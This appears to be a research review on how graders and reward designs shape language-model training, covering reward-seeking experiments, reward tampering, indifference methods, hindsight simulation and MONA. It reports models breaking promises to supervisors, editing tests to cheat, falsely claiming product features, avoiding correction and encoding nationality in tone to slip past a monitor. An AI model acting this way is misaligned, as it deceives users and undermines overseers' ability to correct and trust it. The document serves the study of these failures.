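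Yue and Vance recommend checking the judge before training. A developer can collect the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently and count how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. The categories have to be narrow enough to show where the judge fails. Judges rejected only 18% of Llama's confident, correct answers about capitals, the lowest rate for any kind of question, because most of those questions were about familiar countries. The rate was higher for questions about former states.

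Another option is to keep the judge lenient and raise the reward for "I don't know". With that reward at 0.85, Llama no longer lost the former capitals under the Qwen judge. But the judge still rewarded wrong answers, and the Qwen policy gave about twice as many of them as it did with an answer key.

### Using the policy's own majority vote

A policy can also learn, without a judge, when to abstain. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the answer key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know."

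Training this way scored 0.2 points lower than training with the real answer key, averaged over two policies and three datasets. The policies refused 9–11% of the questions about former capitals they knew. An untrained policy's samples can agree on a wrong answer, but the earlier tests showed that rewarding a single wrong answer has little effect on new questions.

The method works less well when a policy is overconfident. On TriviaQA, Qwen's answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded more wrong answers than right ones. The trained policy scored 3.4 points below one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples fixed this, but a developer would need some questions with known answers to find that threshold.

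Yue and Vance conclude that the grader needs no knowledge. That is true if answers are scored against their answer key, which marks many correct answers on NQ-open wrong. Better-informed graders still produced better policies. Policies trained with Sonnet as the grader scored 2.0 points higher than those trained with the majority vote, and policies trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 3.1 points higher. Neither grader made the policies lose any former capitals at the ordinary threshold.

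This evidence all comes from small models answering short factual questions. The effect was weaker in three even smaller policies, and both lost categories came from PopQA. The researchers also looked at open-ended requests but didn't train a policy on them, because the judges' mistaken rejections there didn't cluster by category. Whether a similar loss could occur in longer answers remains untested.

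### When a policy acts on what it believes its grader rewards

Llama could lose the former capitals without representing a judge, because refusing received more reward on questions of that kind. A more capable policy might also learn what graders reward and choose its answers accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their study, by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measured it by changing what models believed about their graders.

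The researchers trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers written as if the grader's preference were real. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't pass the test by imitation. Stating the preference in the prompt wouldn't have been a good test, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise the test.

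If a model learns that the grader likes one coding style and starts using it, the reason is hard to identify. The model may have inferred that users like the style too, or, as OpenAI adds, the training documents might just have made the style more salient. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a compact way of building lists and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers explicit loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows which party has more influence.

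The method worked fairly well on models trained to please a known party. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the grader influenced the version trained to please users slightly more than users did.

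They then tested four checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew as reinforcement learning continued. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, so the later models weren't just more responsive to authority in general.

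In a test of honesty, some documents said that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others said the reverse. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion and 24% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%.

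The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion didn't make it less honest. Believing the opposite made it keep the promise almost every time. The difference between the two beliefs' effects was also larger for the late checkpoint in a task that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

Reward hacking appears to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to cheat by editing the tests. After this training, the average gap in favour of the grader's preferred style had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

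None of these experiments asked a model to choose between a fact it knew and a false answer it expected the grader to accept, though the falsified reports come closest. If the tendency extends to such cases, a policy that knows about the agency's new head might still name the old one because it expects the grader's knowledge to be outdated. Correcting its belief about the grader might then change its answer without teaching it anything new about the agency.

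The evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a project for a course on AI safety research, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect by applying the same method to public checkpoints of OLMo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, but did not find it.

This result counts against assuming that all such training produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results. They warn that a negative result on a new model could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the setup needs more work. OLMo 3 also probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, so a real effect could have been too small to detect.

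## When a reward should leave a known fact out

A grader that ignores a relevant fact usually rewards worse answers, but there are arguments for calculating some rewards as if a known fact were unknown. The policy might be able to tamper with the evidence for the fact, the fact might have emerged only after the decision, or using it might change how the policy reasons about its choices.

### Agents that can steer what they learn

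The tampering argument comes from work on agents, systems that take actions to earn reward. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that learns what its reward should be while acting to earn it. In their main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child can earn 10 points if the right career is banking but only 1 if it is medicine.

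A learning process assigns a probability $P(R\mid h)$ to each reward function $R$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the right reward and the history only provides evidence about the environment:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Here μ is a possible environment. The process is unriggable if the agent can't shift the average reward function that it expects to learn. This means that

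$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R\Big]$$

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and after any partial history. If the agent can shift this average, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

The child's learning process can be any of these, depending on what the child expects the parents to say. If the parents always agree, the answer is already settled whichever one the child asks, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say banking and the father will say medicine, the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

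Now suppose each parent is equally likely to say banking or medicine, independently of the other. The child can't shift the average by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. But that choice still affects the result whenever the parents disagree. If the mother would say banking and the father medicine, the right career depends on which parent the child asks, so no fixed fact about the world determines it.

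An agent can exploit even an unriggable process. In another example, a coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black at chess, and it normally earns a point for winning. Before the flip, it can reverse the reward so that it earns the point for losing. Either way, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the average reward function doesn't change. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

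An agent with a riggable process may make choices that are worse under every reward function it could learn. Suppose the child knows that the parents will disagree, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking the father would score a point more under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. Every riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice under some reassignment of the rewards.

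A grader could create the same incentive if it relies on a document selected by the policy to identify who heads the agency. The policy can then select whichever document supports the answer that is easiest to produce.

### What the agent would have learned

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what the agent would have learned if it had behaved in some fixed way. They illustrate this with a goal written in an envelope. If the agent must pursue the goal that someone wrote an hour ago, it can't affect that goal, but if it must pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. It again can't affect the goal if it must pursue the one that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but the note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

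To apply the idea to any learning process, the designer chooses a default policy $\pi_0$ and defines

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h).$$

For each possible environment, this averages over what the agent would have learned by following the default policy, so the agent's actual behaviour can't change the result.

The researchers tested the method in a small grid world based on the career example. The father stands one square to the agent's left and the mother two squares to its right. The agent can collect money just above it, worth 10 points if banking is right, or a stethoscope just below it, worth 1 point if medicine is right. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step. The default policy walks to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats her answer as correct. The true scores in the table also use her answer.

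| What the parents will say | Score the ordinary agent expects | Ordinary agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, but they agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say but still walks over to ask her, because banking becomes the right career only once it hears her answer. When both parents would say medicine, it avoids asking. Until it asks, it counts each career as half right, so it goes for the money. When the answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer.

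The counterfactual agent's advantage is partly built in, because it pursues the same standard the researchers used for scoring. The ordinary agent's behaviour is more informative. It asked a pointless question in one case and avoided a useful one in another, each time because doing so brought more reward.

### Rewards that ignore how an event came about

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that works at a concert. It first decides whether to give each visitor an over-18 wristband, and later it serves drinks. Half the visitors are old enough to drink, and two-thirds of visitors look the right age for their group. The robot can ask for ID, but it loses a point each time it does. A person checks 1% of visitors, corrects any wrong wristband decision and takes a point from the robot for it. The robot gains a point for serving someone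 with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

If the robot gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough, it earns 149/300, or about 0.50 points per visitor. If it gives everyone a wristband, it earns 0.99, because a check catches it only once in every 200 visitors. The reward uses the wristband as evidence of age, but the robot controls who gets one.

One solution is to base the reward for serving a drink on whether the visitor would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID. Checking everyone's ID would be a bad policy, scoring −1 point per visitor, but it works well as a default because whether the visitor would have a wristband then depends only on their age. A visitor who looks too young has a one-in-three chance of being old enough, so, leaving aside the rare checks, serving them earns an average of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. Giving them a wristband no longer changes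 that average.

Another solution makes the robot act as though a person checked every visitor. Let $Z$ be the event that nobody checks, and let $I_Z$ be 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The robot then receives

$$R'=c\,I_Z+(1-I_Z)\,R,$$

where $c$ is any constant. The robot still knows that checks are rare. But its reward is the same whatever it does when nobody checks, so only the checked cases affect which policy is best. In those cases, giving a wristband to someone who looks too young earns −1/3 on average, while withholding it earns 0. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent with this reward behaves exactly like one that believes $Z$ is impossible, provided that it can't affect the probability of $Z$.

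Their methods also cover an agent whose reward will change partway through. When the reward changes, the agent receives a correction equal to what it could still have earned under the old reward minus what it expects to earn under the new one. This cancels anything it could gain by preparing for the new reward, so the robot has no reason to hand out extra wristbands before it starts serving drinks.

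### What the protection costs

A reward that leaves out evidence the agent can influence also loses any genuine information in that evidence. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking a parent.

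In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that an agent using the counterfactual method may ignore a real correction if its user wouldn't have made that correction under the default policy. They also analyse direct learning, in which the agent treats what users say as evidence about a fixed intended reward. This lets the agent discount unreliable evidence, but the designer has to specify how likely users are to say each thing under each possible intended reward. If that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. With both methods, the agent may still have an incentive to get more information, and it might do so by unacceptable means, such as interrogating the user.

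Leaving out a fact can also make an agent easier to correct. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits its user. If the agent plans with its current reward function and considers how a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. This result assumes, among other things, that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world.

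Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a version of the wristband reward that still uses human decisions. It counts a drink only when a person has checked the visitor's ID, and it scores the drink by the result of that check. The robot often can't tell whether a check took place, so it does best by serving the people who would pass one. The remaining drawback is that the reward is based on only 1% of visitors.

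### Scoring an answer by how things turned out

Suppose a user asks in March who runs an agency, and the answer correctly names the person in office. A new head takes over in April. A grader that checks the answer against May's records will mark it wrong, although nobody could have given a better answer in March.

For many decisions, this kind of unfairness averages out. If a treatment helps 70% of similar patients and harms the rest, recommending it may be sensible even for a patient whom it later harms. Scoring each recommendation +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms gives an average of 0.4, the same score someone who knew the odds would give in advance. Using outcomes makes individual scores noisier but doesn't favour the wrong decision, as long as the policy can't tamper with the record of outcomes.

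Scoring answers before the outcome is known has its own weakness, because the policy can influence what the evaluator expects. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings given at the end of a conversation, before the customer learned whether the product was suitable. The chatbots learned to make products sound better than they were. One falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted.

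The researchers' alternative is hindsight simulation. A language model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs, and the evaluator sees this before giving a rating. Write $z$ for the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ for the facts about the products, and $U$ for how well things turn out. The two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[U(s,z)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}[U(s,z)].$$

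In the foresight version, the facts come from the customer's beliefs $b$, which the chatbot has just influenced. In the hindsight version, the facts come from a simulation $w$ that doesn't use the conversation. The chatbot can still affect what the customer buys, but it can't make a bad purchase look good by raising expectations.

Language models supplied the ratings during training, and 200 people then tested the resulting chatbots. Utility was −1 for a purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

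| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, even though the advice differed greatly in usefulness. The simulation also didn't need to be very accurate. In a separate test with a small Llama model, utility was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings, 0.18 when a much larger model simulated the outcomes, and 0.12 when the small model simulated them itself. The most important condition was that the chatbot's statements didn't affect the simulated facts.

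These tasks had clear outcomes that a simulator could look up, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect may need a more elaborate simulation.

### Approval that looks ahead

Outcomes can also be the part of the reward that a policy learns to exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that the overseer should judge each step by how useful it seems in advance and should not look at what it led to. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA gives it credit only for the immediate reward and the overseer's approval:

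$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r^{I}+r^{A}.$$

The approval term $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The policy can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

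With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on that difference. The monitor almost never detected this. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they calculated approval. A frozen model made the loan decision from the rewritten text, and its result became the approval score for the rewriting step. The hidden signals returned, because the model being trained could earn approval by passing nationality on to the frozen model. The researchers present this as a concrete example of how hindsight feedback can fail.

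Even a forecast can reintroduce the same problem. If the overseer used a prediction market to decide what to approve, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

MONA and hindsight simulation mostly address different failures. MONA prevents tricks that take several steps, but Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix sycophancy, because a single answer is enough to flatter a user. The same should apply to a false claim about a television, because an overseer who believes the claim will reward it before seeing the outcome. For false answers like this, there is better evidence for showing the evaluator the outcome.

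Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. A policy trained with it can't learn strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see, even good ones. They propose it for future models whose tricks people might not be able to detect. For those models, they expect foresight combined with other protections to be safer than hindsight.

The experiments suggest that the main question is whether the policy can distort the information the score is based on. In the shopping task, the chatbot could distort expectations but not the product facts. In the loan task, the policy could distort the text that determined the outcome.

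### Answering from an earlier date

Some tasks require a model to ignore facts from after a certain date. Someone testing an investment strategy on data from 2015, for example, needs advice that uses only what people knew in 2015. A grader that rewards whatever turned out to be true would encourage the policy to use later knowledge stored in its weights. The resulting errors don't average out, because that knowledge includes the result.

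In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could leave out what they knew about later events when told to answer from an earlier date. Telling a model to use only information from before a certain date worked better than telling it to imagine that it was that date, and putting the instruction before the question worked better than putting it after. On questions about single events, GPT-5.4 still gave the later answer 22.25% of the time on average.

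To reduce the use of information from after a cutoff date, the researchers trained models to criticise answers. Each training example contained a question, a cutoff date and a proposed answer. The model learned to explain whether the answer used later information and then give a verdict. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the rate of answers that used later information fell from 76.75% to 0.75%, compared with 35.5% after ordinary training on example answers.

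The leakage measure counts any answer that matches the later event, including a good forecast. GPT-5.4's rate was 49.6% when the cutoff was one day before the event and 7.2% when it was 30 days before. Ding and colleagues attribute the general pattern to models' weak sense of exact dates, but events are also easier to predict a day ahead than a month ahead. A rate near zero might mean that the trained model has stopped making some reasonable predictions.

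Another test used longer, encyclopedia-style answers and measured the share of claims that relied on facts from after the cutoff date. Training on critiques that accounted for the cutoff lowered this share to 14.0%. Training on critiques that checked only whether claims were true left it at 22.0%, about the same as before training. A grader that checks facts without accounting for dates is therefore unlikely to teach a policy to respect a cutoff.

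Leaving a later fact out of the grader's input should be more reliable than telling the grader to ignore it. But a fact already in the grader's weights can't be withheld this way, so the grader may need to be trained to ignore it.

### Newcomb's problem and the overseer

The decision-theory argument concerns Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing \$1,000. A predictor has already put \$1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time.

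Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. An agent expects 0.9 × \$1,000,000, or \$900,000, if it takes one box, and 0.1 × \$1,000,000 + \$1,000, or \$101,000, if it takes both. By this reasoning, it should take one box.

Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it can cause. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and taking both boxes adds \$1,000 either way, so the agent should take both.

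Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks what happens when an agent tries to earn a high score from an overseer, as a policy does with a grader. The overseer scores the action by estimating how much value it produced:

$$r=\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,o],$$

where $U$ is the value, $a$ is the action and $o$ is what the overseer observes of the world. An overseer using causal decision theory replaces $a$ with $\operatorname{do}(a)$, which treats the action as though someone had set it from outside. Learning the action then says nothing about what the predictor had already done.

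If the overseer sees how much money the agent received, the action adds no information and the score depends only on the money. The agent's own decision theory then determines its choice. An evidential agent takes one box because it expects a higher score that way, and a causal agent takes both for the same reason.

Now suppose someone invests the money out of the overseer's sight, so the overseer sees only the choice. An evidential overseer scores one box at 900,000 and both boxes at 101,000. A causal agent now takes one box too, because this causes a higher score. If a causal overseer thinks the closed box has a 50% chance of being full, it scores one box at 500,000 and both at 501,000, so either kind of agent takes both boxes.

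| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Causal | Evidential | Both boxes | One box |
| Evidential | Causal | One box | Both boxes |
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's theory to govern the agent's behaviour must have the overseer assign the score before seeing the result. This makes the score less accurate and may slow learning.

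The argument matters only if designers trust the overseer's decision theory more than the agent's. If both use the same theory, the overseer can look at the result without changing the agent's choice. The proofs also cover only single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world. They assume that the overseer bases its estimate entirely on the world or entirely on the action. Oesterheld leaves open which theory, if any, describes current reinforcement learning. For ordinary factual questions, the two theories will almost always recommend the same answer, so the argument is a weak reason for a grader to ignore a fact.

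### Whether insensitive graders are protected

Leaving out a known fact protects a grader from manipulation only if the designer chooses which fact to leave out, and why. The grader should ignore only evidence from channels that the policy can influence, because ignoring other evidence loses accuracy without preventing manipulation. The grader also needs a sound assumption to use in place of the fact, such as the age that an ID check would reveal.

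Most of the insensitivity that researchers have measured was unintended. Ordinary preference training lets a reward model neglect its prompt, and the judges that Lee and colleagues tested disregarded references despite instructions to use them. Franzone and colleagues, however, deliberately trained graders to rank abstaining above answering from memory.

The judges in the reference experiments were also insensitive to the wrong input, the reference answers. A policy in training normally can't alter these, so ignoring them doesn't protect a judge from manipulation by the policy. The policy does control its own answers, and text in an answer can sway an LLM judge. It can't affect users' remarks when developers train it on a fixed set of prompts, but in a long conversation its earlier answers may influence what the user says next.

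Once developers freeze a grader's weights, the policy can't change the grader's parametric knowledge. But the policy may still be able to manipulate the grader, because a grader with frozen weights can take its facts from text that the policy wrote. Armstrong and colleagues note that any learning process can be rewritten as one fixed reward function over complete histories, and that one can't tell from that function whether the process was riggable.

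A fixed belief can also go out of date, as in the agency example. Suppose graders with outdated beliefs receive many announcements of new appointments, a share $f$ of which are forged. A grader that accepts them all is right in a share $1-f$ of cases, and one that ignores them all is right in a share $f$. Ignoring them is more accurate only if more than half are forged.

Announcements are unlikely to be forged when the developer supplies them. If the policy writes them and earns reward when the grader accepts them, the share of forgeries could rise during training until a grader that accepts announcements is usually wrong. Insensitivity to announcements could therefore be harmful when they come from the developer and useful when they come from the policy.

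The judges resisted absurd references much more than plausible ones. Their resistance rose with the strength of their prior beliefs, which is a poor substitute for knowing whether a source is trustworthy. A policy that learns to get false answers accepted would probably settle on plausible ones, since the judges resist those least.

Strong prior beliefs can still be useful. The judges' beliefs seemed strongest on facts that never change, where a fixed assumption is safest. A grader with a strong belief that muscle doesn't turn into fat may resist a false claim about it from any source. But it would also resist a developer's correction, and it would have less protection against false claims about recent or obscure facts.

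Three of the four judges that Shah and colleagues tested took a source's reliability into account when told about it. This suggests that developers could build judges that are more selective about what they ignore, at least where the judge has no strong belief of its own.

Developers could check whether they had succeeded by running the with-and-without test twice, adding a fact to the reference material the first time and to the policy's answer the second. A protected grader's margin should change when the fact is in the reference material but not when the answer asserts it without support, whether the fact is famous or obscure. If the change depends mainly on how well known the fact is, the grader's prior belief is the more likely explanation.
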